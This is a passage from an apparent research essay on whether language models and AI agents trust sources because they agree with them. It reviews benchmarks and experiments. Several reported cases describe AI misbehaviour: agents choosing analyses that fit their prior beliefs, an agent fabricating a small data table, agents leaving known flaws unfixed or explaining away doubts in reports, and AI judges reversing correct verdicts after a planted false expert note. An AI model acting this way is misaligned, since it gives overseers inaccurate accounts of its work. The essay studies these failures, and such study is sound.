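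Agreement and qualifications both affected trust, but agreement had more than twice the effect (0.195 against 0.075 on a standard measure, roughly the share of the variation in trust that each explained). Participants trusted an engineer who agreed with them about as much as a doctor whose views they didn't know (average ratings of 5.05 and 4.92). They trusted a doctor who disagreed with them about as much as an engineer whose views they didn't know (4.01 and 3.98). Yet in an earlier survey, a separate group of participants had not considered an expert's politics very relevant.

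Some of this could be sound reasoning, for the same reason as in Caticha and colleagues' experiment. Someone who is confident in their view on abortion has grounds to doubt the judgement of a researcher who rejects it. Agreement also had a larger effect on more confident participants, as Bayes' rule would predict. It is harder to justify participants' belief that a researcher who agreed with them had spent longer studying the topic and had a more relevant degree, even though the biography described both. UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose* calls this a halo effect. Someone who then defends their view by citing the researcher's qualifications is reasoning in a circle, since they overrate those qualifications only because the researcher agrees with them.

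Trust based on agreement can extend to subjects unrelated to the original dispute. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people thought others who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to these people for help even when someone else was more accurate. Shared politics gave participants little reason to expect better answers on these tasks, so the result is stronger evidence of a mistake than a low rating on the disputed question would be.

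### Separating agreement from quality

None of these studies shows whether language models make the same mistake, because none varies both how much a source agrees with the model and how good the source is, then measures the model's trust in that source on a different question. Measuring whether models accept a claim isn't enough either, because acceptance can also depend on how many sources support it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small models that some of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature. When the forecast was plausible, a model became more likely than not to accept it once three experts or about nine unreliable peers had accepted it.

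Banerjee and Moghaddas found that a claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the model's assigned personality combined almost as if they were a single quantity. They interpret this quantity as how well the claim fits the model's prior beliefs. This might mean that models don't distinguish between doubting a claim and doubting its source. But Bayes' rule also combines prior belief and the strength of the evidence into one final belief, so a model that judged the claim and its source separately could produce a similar pattern.

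A better experiment would use several fictional sources, so that the model could not have formed an opinion of them in training. Some would have answered 18 of 20 earlier questions correctly, and others 12. Each source would either agree or disagree with the model about a fact of which the model is 95% confident. The source would then answer an unrelated question, of the same kind as those in its record, on which the model has no view. How far the model moved towards that answer would show how much it now trusted the source.

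The table gives the probability a careful reader should assign to the source's next answer being right. It uses Olsson's model and assumes the reader considered every level of reliability equally likely before seeing the record.

| Source's record | Trust before the disputed fact | After the source agrees | After the source disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 right | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 12 of 20 right | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

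The better record should therefore raise trust by about 0.27, and agreement should raise it by only 0.03 or 0.04, so a small effect of agreement would be normal. In Güngör and colleagues' study, agreement had twice as large an effect as qualifications. If agreement had an effect as large as the record's, or twice as large, the model would be trusting sources for agreeing with it far more than the evidence justifies.

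The disputed facts should include some that the model has wrong, such as the name of an official who has since left office. These would show how much trust a source loses by correcting the model. The table would stay the same, because a careful reader can't tell these facts from the others in advance. Repeating the experiment with real news outlets would then show how much a learned opinion of the outlet changes the result.

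The experimenter should also ask about the disputed fact again, to see whether the model uses its trust in the source to defend its belief. When a source with 18 right answers out of 20 denies the fact, a careful reader's belief should fall from 0.95 to 0.75. A reader who counted the denial twice would end at 0.79, which is hard to distinguish from 0.75. If the source had answered only two earlier questions, both correctly, the careful reader would end at 0.86 and the other at 0.92. Short records would therefore make double counting easier to detect, but also more harmful, because a single disagreement changes trust much more when the reader has little else to judge the source by.

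## Recognising a poor source and giving it less weight

An experiment that compares the effect of a source's record with the effect of its agreement with the model assumes that models make some use of the record, but they may not. To discount a poor source, a model has to recognise that the source is poor and then let this change its answer, and it can do the first without the second. Circular trust also depends on the second step, because a model that rates a source lower for contradicting it protects its belief only if it also gives the source's claim less weight.

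### Relevance before credibility

An early study suggested that models paid little attention to signs of credibility. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer from the passages alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported.

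The team then had a language model edit the passages. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral left its win rate about the same or lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when the edit added an opening line saying that the text was about the question. The five models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, seem to have relied on relevance, as the retriever in the first RAG system did.

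The models were not clearly wrong to ignore the references, since a passage is no more likely to be true after a language model has inserted some. Wan and colleagues also left out the web addresses, so the models could not consider the publisher. But the study did find an early sign of a gap between how models judge evidence and how they use it. When models rated how convincing a passage was, their ratings bore little relation to its win rate.

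### Real outlets and numerical claims

In Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that appeared in July 2026, a model answers a numerical question, is told that a named news site gave a certain figure, and answers again. The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, real web searches, World Bank statistics and American opinion surveys. One question is what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. To produce the site's figure, the team multiplied the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three.

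The 132 news sites fall into six equal groups, combining two levels of reliability with three levels of popularity. The team varied the accuracy of the claims independently of the sites, so it could measure the effects of source reliability and claim accuracy on the models' responses separately. It ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change in a model's answer and the reliability of the site. It would be 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes, and 0 if reliability made no difference. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer:

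improvement = |prior − truth| − |claim − truth|

For example, Africa has 54 countries. If a model first answers 50, the improvement is 4 − 1 = 3 for a claim of 53 and 4 − 14 = −10 for a claim of 40. A discerning model should move further toward 53 than toward 40.

Overall, source discernment was 0.03, and no model scored above 0.06. The changes followed the sites' popularity slightly more closely, with a correlation of 0.07. Both effects are tiny, but Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

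The 0.03 makes the models look a little worse than they are. It pools questions with answers of very different sizes, so much of the variation in how far a model moves has nothing to do with the source. Even a discerning model would score well below 1. A second measure avoids this by comparing trials with the same question and the same claim but different sites. On this measure, models moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of pairs, where 50% is chance. Ties, in which the site's name made no difference, count as half. There may be many of them, because a model moves equally far for both sites if it keeps its answer both times or adopts the claim outright both times.

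A model could reasonably ignore the site's name if it doubted that the site had made the claim. To test this explanation, the team told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search, but source discernment stayed near zero. With 2,000 trials for each version, the test could have missed an increase of a few hundredths, but not a large one.

### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own judgement

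Ashkinaze and colleagues also had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer, to see whether they misjudged the sites or failed to act on their judgement. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside reliability scores, so the models had a fair but imperfect idea of which sites were good. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.089 with the outside scores. The models therefore misjudged many sites and often failed to act on their own ratings, even though the prompt told them to change their answers more for more reliable sources.

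Even the 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their opinions of the sites, because they saw the claim before they rated the site. A surprising figure could make a model both lower its rating and change its answer less. Ratings and changes would then be correlated even if the site's name played no part. This may partly explain why source discernment was only about half of what we would expect if each site had a fixed rating and reliability affected the answers only through that rating (roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19). Random variation in the ratings or differences between models could also explain the gap. A direct test would compare a model's ratings of the same site after claims that agreed and disagreed with its first answer. Lower ratings after disagreement could still be sound, as in the Bovens–Hartmann model, but they would show that the model's opinion of a site depends partly on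 its own beliefs.

### Better at judging claims, no better at judging sources

Truth discernment varied much more between models, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Across all models, a wrong first answer moved towards the truth in 21.3% of trials and away from it in 22.1%. The test was hard because about four in five claims were false. The measure can also penalise a model that treats all claims alike. A model that answered 50 for Africa and always moved halfway to the claim would change its answer by 1.5 for the claim of 53 and by 5 for the claim of 40. A score of zero may therefore require some resistance to wild claims.

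Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four pairs of older and newer models from the same developer. Truth discernment rose in every pair, for example from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5. Source discernment rose only between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It hardly changed in two of the other pairs and fell from 0.06 in GPT-4o to 0.03 in GPT-5. Larger models also tended to have better truth discernment than smaller ones, but their gains in source discernment were less consistent.

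Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning is enough to judge whether a figure is plausible, but judging a news site takes specific knowledge that training may not provide. Another possible reason is that a model with more knowledge relies less on the source, so the source's quality has less effect on its answer. When the model's first answer was right and the claim was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

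A model can judge a figure's plausibility only by what it already believes, so this skill should work best where its beliefs are accurate. Consistent with this, across 65 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of a model's first answers had a correlation of 0.58 with its ratio of good changes to bad ones. Outside evidence therefore tended to help less when models knew less about the questions. A model that weighs claims by their content and ignores who made them hardly uses trust at all, so it isn't trusting sources circularly. But even an excellent source will have trouble correcting its false beliefs.

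### Swapping two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested several models more recent than any in Learn2Discern. Their prompts included each source's record, so the models didn't need to know anything about the source already. In one of their fictional cases, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt lists eight earlier reports from each observer, all checked afterwards. One observer was right seven times and the other four.

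The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. In separate conversations, they asked the model which observer had the better record and which location the evidence supported. They measured how much the swap raised the share of answers siding with the observer who now had the better record, in percentage points. An effect of 0 means the records made no difference on balance, and 100 means the model always sided with the observer who had the better record. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases.

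| Model | Named the better record | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models could tell which record was better, but they differed greatly in how much they used that judgement. For some models, Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model had named the better record both before and after the swap. The effects barely changed, so failure to recognise the better source can't explain the small effects.

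It is less clear how large the effect should be. A reader who began with no idea of how reliable the observers were should expect the one with seven successes to be right 80% of the time and the other 50%. When the two disagree, the better one has an 80% chance of being right. With no other evidence, a reader who had to choose should side with the observer with the better record every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. But each case also included a trusted record of the situation earlier that day. A reader who thought it more than 80% likely that the binder had stayed where it was could reasonably give the same answer before and after the swap. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these cases.

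This defence doesn't work for every model. In related cases, changing the order of the information shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 43.7 points, even though the order has no bearing on where the binder is. Swapping the records shifted them by only 0.7 points.

Asking a model to pick the better of two unequal track records may also be too easy a test of whether it recognises a good source. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in 0.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 4.3%. GPT-6 Sol recognised it in 99% and Grok 4.3 in 100%, and both relied heavily on the records. Some of the gap between recognising a good source and using it may therefore come from poor understanding of the records.

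Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models themselves with extended reasoning switched off, but used the providers' default settings for commercial models. This difference in settings may have lowered the Qwen scores. Restating the facts and adding a rule for weighing them greatly increased the effect in two of the three Qwen models tested this way, so the low scores aren't a fixed limit of these models.

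GPT-6 Sol's result limits what we can conclude about current models from Learn2Discern, because the newest model in that benchmark was GPT-5 and at least one later model can give a track record its full weight. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are also newer than GPT-5, used the records much less. GPT-6 Sol's score also doesn't show that it would discount a poor newspaper. It was given the records and had no prior belief about the binder, whereas a model in Learn2Discern has to recall a real site's reputation and apply it to a claim that may contradict its own answer.

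### Impossible statistics among several sources

Most documents don't come with a track record, so a reader often has to judge them by their contents. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice when a source's statistics can't be right. They ran more than a million trials on six models: three Claude models, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate.

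In one scenario, an analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts estimates that a company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval (a standard range of uncertainty) from 72% to 78%. In another version, the interval runs from 74.97% to 75.03%. An interval that narrow would require data from roughly eight million accounts.

The other two scenarios contain less obvious flaws. In one, an analyst tests an advertising campaign in 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect.) The regions can be divided into two equal groups in only 3,432 ways, so this kind of test can't give a p-value below about 0.0003. In the other, a report estimates how common a disease is and gives a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of data that are too noisy to agree so closely.

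Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 82%, the analyst's estimate is 49% and the model's is 54%, the result is 28/33, or about 0.85. This means the model's estimate is about 85% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's.

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, impossible statistics had nearly as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and 0.58. Describing a sound method without any statistics had a strong effect. Adding valid statistics increased that effect, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of the same increase. Impossible statistics should not have increased the effect at all, and a careful reader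 might well have trusted the analyst less for reporting them.

The models could often find these flaws when that was their only task. In a separate test, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's claim alone and asked them to review it for statistical problems. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. They also checked how often the models, when shown the figure in the chat, questioned it in their reasoning. The ranges below are across models, and the last column leaves out GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is hidden.

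| Scenario | Identified the flaw in the claim alone | Questioned the figure in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Customers kept | 95–100% | 12–29% |
| Advertising | 0–23% | 1–5% |
| Disease | 20–97% | 1–6% |

The overall figure of 74% combines different failures. In the advertising scenario, the models mostly failed to recognise the flaw. In the customer scenario, they recognised it, and the stronger ones made some use of that recognition. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources. Valid statistics raised this share from 60% to 72% for Opus 4.5, from 44% to 66% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 45% to 62% for GPT-5.4. With the impossible interval, the shares were 60%, 44% and 46%, about the same as with no statistics, so these three models neither credited nor penalised the analyst for it.

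The disease scenario shows most clearly that models can recognise a flaw without using that ability when they weigh evidence. Five of the six models identified the flaw at least 75% of the time when they saw the claim alone. But in the chat, all six gave the analyst *more* influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. This may be partly because the models were asked to find problems in the review prompt, but only to give an estimate in the chat.

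Models often followed the analyst even when they noted in the chat that something was wrong with the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82%, while the analyst reported 49% with an interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that this "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. In the customer scenario, models that questioned the figure still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

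A precise number might also pull a model's estimate towards it even if the model doesn't trust the source. Pradhan and Goley therefore asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst in 76% to 100% of trials when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave a bare figure. So the models seemed to find the analyst credible.

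Technical language didn't always sway the models, however. When the analyst described a method that was wrong for the task, the claim influenced them little more than a bare figure did. The models also usually identified this flaw when they saw the claim alone, so here they both recognised the problem and gave the source less weight. Pradhan and Goley think the models respond to wording typical of sound analysis without evaluating the method. That is hard to establish from this comparison, because the unsuitable methods also came with fewer details about the data.

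### Looking for the flaw inside the model

A model's internal activations might encode that a statistic is impossible even when its answer doesn't mention it. To test this, Pradhan and Goley trained probes, simple classifiers like the one that detected outdated facts, on the activations of Qwen and OLMo. One set of probes learned to distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, and another valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it couldn't succeed by learning one scenario's wording. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, and guessing would give 0.5.

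When the models read the whole chat, the probes for method scored 0.83 on Qwen and 0.92 on OLMo, but those for statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's claim alone, the probes for statistics averaged 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models represent whether the statistics are valid when they read a claim by itself, but that this signal disappears when they combine several sources.

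The second half of that conclusion depends on the first, and there is reason to doubt that these probes detected validity. They separated valid from impossible advertising claims well, yet Qwen and OLMo almost never identified the advertising flaw in words. Probes trained on the customer scenario also tended to sort the disease claims the wrong way round, and the averages count a consistently reversed result as a success. The probes may have learned to detect very small numbers, since the impossible customer and advertising claims both contain a tiny p-value, while the impossible disease claim contains an unusually high correlation.

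The results of a different test fit the models' behaviour better. Pradhan and Goley disrupted Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time to see where it affected the estimate. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, so Qwen appears to process the two in much the same way. They ran this test with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply when a model reasons at length.

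### A different fault from circular trust

Qwen3.8-27B had no belief about the binder, and Opus 4.5 had none about how common the disease was, so disagreement with a stored belief can't explain why one ignored a good record or the other accepted an impossible correlation. Many of the errors in these studies seem to come from trusting what looks like good evidence, such as a detailed method or a precise figure. The slight preference for popular news sites may be another example.

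Trust based on appearance often has the opposite effect to circular trust, which makes a reader give up too little of a belief. In the running example, a denial from a poor source that deserves a trust of only 0.20 should hardly change the reader's belief in H. But if the source looks professional enough for the reader to trust it at 0.80, that belief falls from 0.95 to 0.68, which is too far for a belief that is probably true. The two errors are harder to tell apart when a good source looks bad, because a reader who distrusts it for its layout ends up with almost the same belief as one who counts its denial twice.

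Judging documents by their appearance can also protect a model's existing beliefs. Models can find flaws in a document when asked, but they seldom look for them unprompted. If a model looked harder at documents that contradicted it, it would find more wrong with them. Each criticism might be fair, but the model's beliefs would survive mainly because it had not examined the documents that agreed with it. Gemini 3 may have done something like this when it searched Karpathy's thumbnails for signs of forgery, although the signs it found were not real. Pradhan and Goley's scenarios can't show whether models scrutinise selectively, because the models had no prior view to defend.

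Circular trust can also do less harm when a model makes little use of its own judgement of a source. The models in Learn2Discern acted only loosely on their own ratings, so an unfairly low rating would have had a limited effect on their answers. GPT-6 Sol made full use of what it knew about the two observers. If it relied as fully on an opinion it had formed because a source disagreed with it, circular trust would have its full effect on its answers.

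## Prior beliefs in the work of research agents

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose what the model read. A research agent chooses for itself, and its existing beliefs can affect the result through each choice. Suppose an agent that still believes Wolf governs Pennsylvania has to report on the state's budget. It might search for "Governor Wolf budget", which finds mostly old pages. It might open the results that name Wolf and skip those that name Shapiro. When analysing data, it could pick a method that gives the answer it expects, or look for faults only in results that surprise it. It could also stop searching as soon as it finds evidence that supports its belief. The finished report might then leave out the contrary evidence and show no sign of a conflict.

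### A wrong hypothesis at the start of a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured several of these stages separately. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each with a set of short documents and a question, such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time named the right author, and three later records named the wrong one. The agent could make up to eight calls to a keyword search and a document reader. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong author, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check.

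This suggestion lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, and Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 percentage points. The table covers the other five. "Counter-evidence" means documents that name the right author, and the arrows go from the result with no suggestion to the result with a wrong one. The last two columns show the change in points when Xiao and Yu also told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

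| Model | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened it | Accuracy lost (points) | Instruction: opening | Instruction: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
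| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 |

The two GPT models went wrong when searching. After the wrong suggestion, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, up from 14%, and the keyword search returned documents that repeated it. When Sol opened counter-evidence, it never gave the suggested answer. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but often didn't open it. MiniMax and GLM-5 opened it in most runs but still lost accuracy.

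With the instruction, the first three models read more counter-evidence, and their accuracy rose by about as much. GLM-5 became far more accurate but opened hardly any more. MiniMax opened more but became less accurate. An instruction to open a source for each candidate also lowered its accuracy, by 12.5 points. Reading both sides helps only an agent that can tell which side has the better evidence. MiniMax had trouble with this even without a suggestion, giving the wrong author in 23% of the runs in which it had opened counter-evidence. With the suggestion, it did so in 45%. The number of opposing documents an agent opens is therefore a poor measure of how well it weighs them.

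The wrong belief in this experiment came from the user, so the agents may have been deferring to the user rather than defending their own view. Searching for a suggested name is also a natural way to check it. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the only clear effect was an improvement in GLM-5. But in a fictional world that hypothesis is a blind guess, and an agent has little reason to defend it.

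An agent can also form a belief from the first thing it finds. In another test, the first page of results always held one document for the right candidate and one for the wrong candidate, and only their order changed. Putting the wrong candidate's document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, only Qwen3-Next showed a clear effect of order. Some agents may have stopped too early. When the wrong candidate's document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the runs where it never opened a document for the right candidate, and in none of the 58 runs where it did.

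### Identical data under different labels

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, by Eddie Yang of Purdue University, tests beliefs that agents acquired in training. Yang first measured these beliefs by asking four agents which of two claims was more likely, in 162 comparisons per subject. All four thought alcohol was more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause pharyngeal (throat) cancer. Each agent then received a synthetic data set, wrote and ran its own code, and gave an estimate and a yes-or-no conclusion. Yang changed the labels on the data but kept the numbers the same.

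| Subject | Label opposing the agents' beliefs | Neutral label | Label fitting their beliefs | Question | True answer in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Does it cause throat cancer? | Yes (odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9) |
| Elections | United States, 2024 | Country X | Venezuela, 2024 | Did manipulation shift the margin by more than 0.5 points? | Yes (about 0.9 points) |
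| Geopolitics | China against Taiwan | State A against island state B | Turkey against Cyprus | Is decisive success in 2028 more likely than not? | Yes (probability of 0.58) |

An odds ratio of 1.8 means that the odds of cancer are 1.8 times as high for people with the exposure as for people without it. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their measured beliefs matched the table's labels, except that Sol rated state A's success as the least likely of the three geopolitical claims. Each data set had ten versions, and each agent did five runs per version under each label. This made 50 runs per agent under each label and 1,800 runs in total.

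In all three subjects, agents answered yes most often under the label that fitted their beliefs and least often under the one that opposed them. Their estimates followed the same order. They found more manipulation in the "Venezuelan" election than in the "American" one, and gave Turkey a better chance than China. In medicine, where the gap was widest, GLM-5.2 concluded in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccination runs that the exposure caused cancer, and its average odds ratio was about 0.41 higher for alcohol. The gap in conclusions was 84 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 70 for Gemini. Sol's conclusions depended somewhat on the label in elections, but not in medicine or geopolitics.

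The right answer was always yes, so a belief that the exposure was harmful made the agents more accurate. Yang therefore ran the medical task another 600 times on data in which the exposure had no effect. The table shows how often each agent wrongly concluded that the exposure caused cancer.

| Agent | Vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | 26% | 46% |
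| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 40% | 32% |

When the label changed from vaccination to alcohol, the agents' estimates changed much less than their conclusions. The average odds ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.13 for Gemini and from 1.08 to 1.14 for GLM-5.2, and it hardly moved for Opus 4.8 and Sol. Yet Opus 4.8 took its estimates as proof of harm in about a quarter of the alcohol runs and in none of the vaccination runs. Sol's conclusions depended less on the label but weren't always more accurate, since it wrongly blamed vaccination more often than any other agent.

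### From a framing effect to motivated reasoning

Yang separates three descriptions of such behaviour, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. A *framing effect* means that the conclusion changes with the label while the data stay the same, and comparing labels is enough to show it. A *prior-aligned* effect follows the agent's beliefs, so the researcher also has to measure those beliefs separately. An agent following Bayes' rule would behave this way. *Motivated reasoning* means that the agent searches for, uses or judges evidence selectively, in favour of what it already believed. An agent following Bayes' rule and one engaged in motivated reasoning can reach the same final answer, so the researcher needs a record of the steps to tell them apart.

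The experiment clearly shows effects aligned with the agents' prior beliefs. It can't show whether those effects were the right size, because comparing pairs of claims reveals which claim an agent finds more likely, but not how probable it thinks either one is.

The evidence for motivated reasoning is clearest in medicine because the same mistake in analysis has opposite effects in the two data sets. Both include information from before the exposure, such as patients' earlier health, and from after it, such as later doctor's visits and medicines. A good analysis adjusts only for the earlier information, since the exposure may have changed what came later. Adjusting for the later information as well hides the harm in the first data set and creates a false appearance of harm in the second.

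An agent that adjusts for later visits because it thinks vaccinated people see doctors more often should do so in both data sets, whatever the result. An agent that chooses an analysis for its result would adjust only where this gives the answer it expects. The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis included information from later visits.

| Agent | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccination | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccination |
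|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the mistake hid harm, Gemini and GLM-5.2 made it more often for vaccination than for alcohol, and when it created harm, they made it only for alcohol. Opus 4.8 showed the pattern only in the first data set, where it ran an average of another 4.5 commands for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol after running the correct analysis. When there was no harm to find, the two figures were almost equal. The election and geopolitical tasks had no reversed version, and their process evidence was weaker. An agent that analysed American and Venezuelan returns differently might have had real reasons to think the two electoral systems differ.

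An agent can reasonably run extra checks after a surprising result, since surprise is a reason to suspect an error. But it shouldn't drop a better analysis for a worse one just because the worse one gives the expected answer. If it then cites that answer as support for its belief, its reasoning is circular, and its own calculation serves as the trusted source.

But the choice of analysis explains only part of the difference in conclusions. If the label had affected conclusions only through the decision to adjust for later information, conclusions could not have differed between labels by more than that decision did. When the data contained real harm, Gemini's conclusions differed by 70 points between labels, while its use of the later information differed by only 8. The differences were 88 and 32 points for GLM-5.2, and 84 and 60 for Opus 4.8. The rest must come from other choices or from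 the last step, in which the agent decides whether an estimate is convincing. A belief can properly count in that step, so the agents seem to have combined some motivated reasoning with a good deal of ordinary reliance on priors. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning only "suggestive".

Yang also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce the effect, using GLM-5.2 and the data with real harm. One version of the task stated that the goal was the total causal effect of the exposure. Another also pointed out that the later visits and medicines came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 found harm from vaccination in 12% of the original runs, 28% with the first clarification and 46% with both. It found harm from alcohol in 100% of runs in all three versions. The gap between the two labels' average odds ratios shrank from about 0.41 to 0.33 and then 0.15. With both clarifications, the estimates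 were fairly similar, but the agent still found harm from alcohol 54 percentage points more often than from vaccination. The instructions therefore seem to have improved the analysis more than they changed how the agent judged its results.

### Explaining away a doubt

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examines 800 runs in which eight agents took research tasks from a first idea to a written report. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro generated data containing slips and tested how well models could detect them. Accuracy reached 100% on an early version of the data, in which the slips were easy to detect. The agent later made the slips much fainter. No model then exceeded 85%, and the agent announced that it had refuted its hypothesis.

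In its report, the agent considered whether the synthetic data might be harder than real data and called this "plausible". It then dismissed the idea with three irrelevant arguments, one of which compared two different kinds of model. The agent's own earlier result was strong evidence that the difficulty of the data had decided the outcome. The agent may have had a good reason to make the task harder, but that would not have ruled out this explanation. Here the agent was protecting a conclusion that it had reached during the work and that contradicted its original hypothesis.

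An AI judge with access to each run's code and logs found confirmation bias in 258 of the 800 runs. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement on confirmation bias separately. They define confirmation bias as attending only to favourable data while ignoring failed checks and counter-evidence. An agent could do that to get a publishable result or through carelessness, so the count doesn't measure the influence of prior beliefs. The judge also found that in 660 runs the agent identified a serious flaw during self-review and left it uncorrected.

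### Judges that have heard a verdict

An AI judge can also start with a verdict in mind. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could inspect files, query databases or search the web to decide whether another agent had completed its task. The researchers first ran each judge without a hint, then told it that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this false claim overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct.

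In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge checked the database, found all 200, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then ruled that the agent had failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In another case, an agent was supposed to analyse a database with about 240,000 current salaries but had made up a table of 12 rows. Without a note about the work, the judge made 30 tool calls, discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. With a note saying that an expert had approved it, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95% complete.

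For the two Claude judges, the first kind of error was far more common. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, they investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The two open-weight judges more often cut their search short or invented a reason for the new verdict. The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer. This may only mean judges work longer when the evidence contradicts the expert, but it suggests that more checking alone won't solve the problem.

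Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though the judges were abandoning their own findings in favour of someone else's. Some deference was reasonable, since the judge could not have known that the note was false. But in the database case the judge deferred too much. It was 70% confident of failure with the note, after being 99% confident of success on much the same evidence without it. By Bayes' rule, a change that large would be justified only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time.

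A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced helpful reversals, in which a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. About a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, so a judge that ignores every earlier opinion loses some of that benefit.

### Whose prior counts

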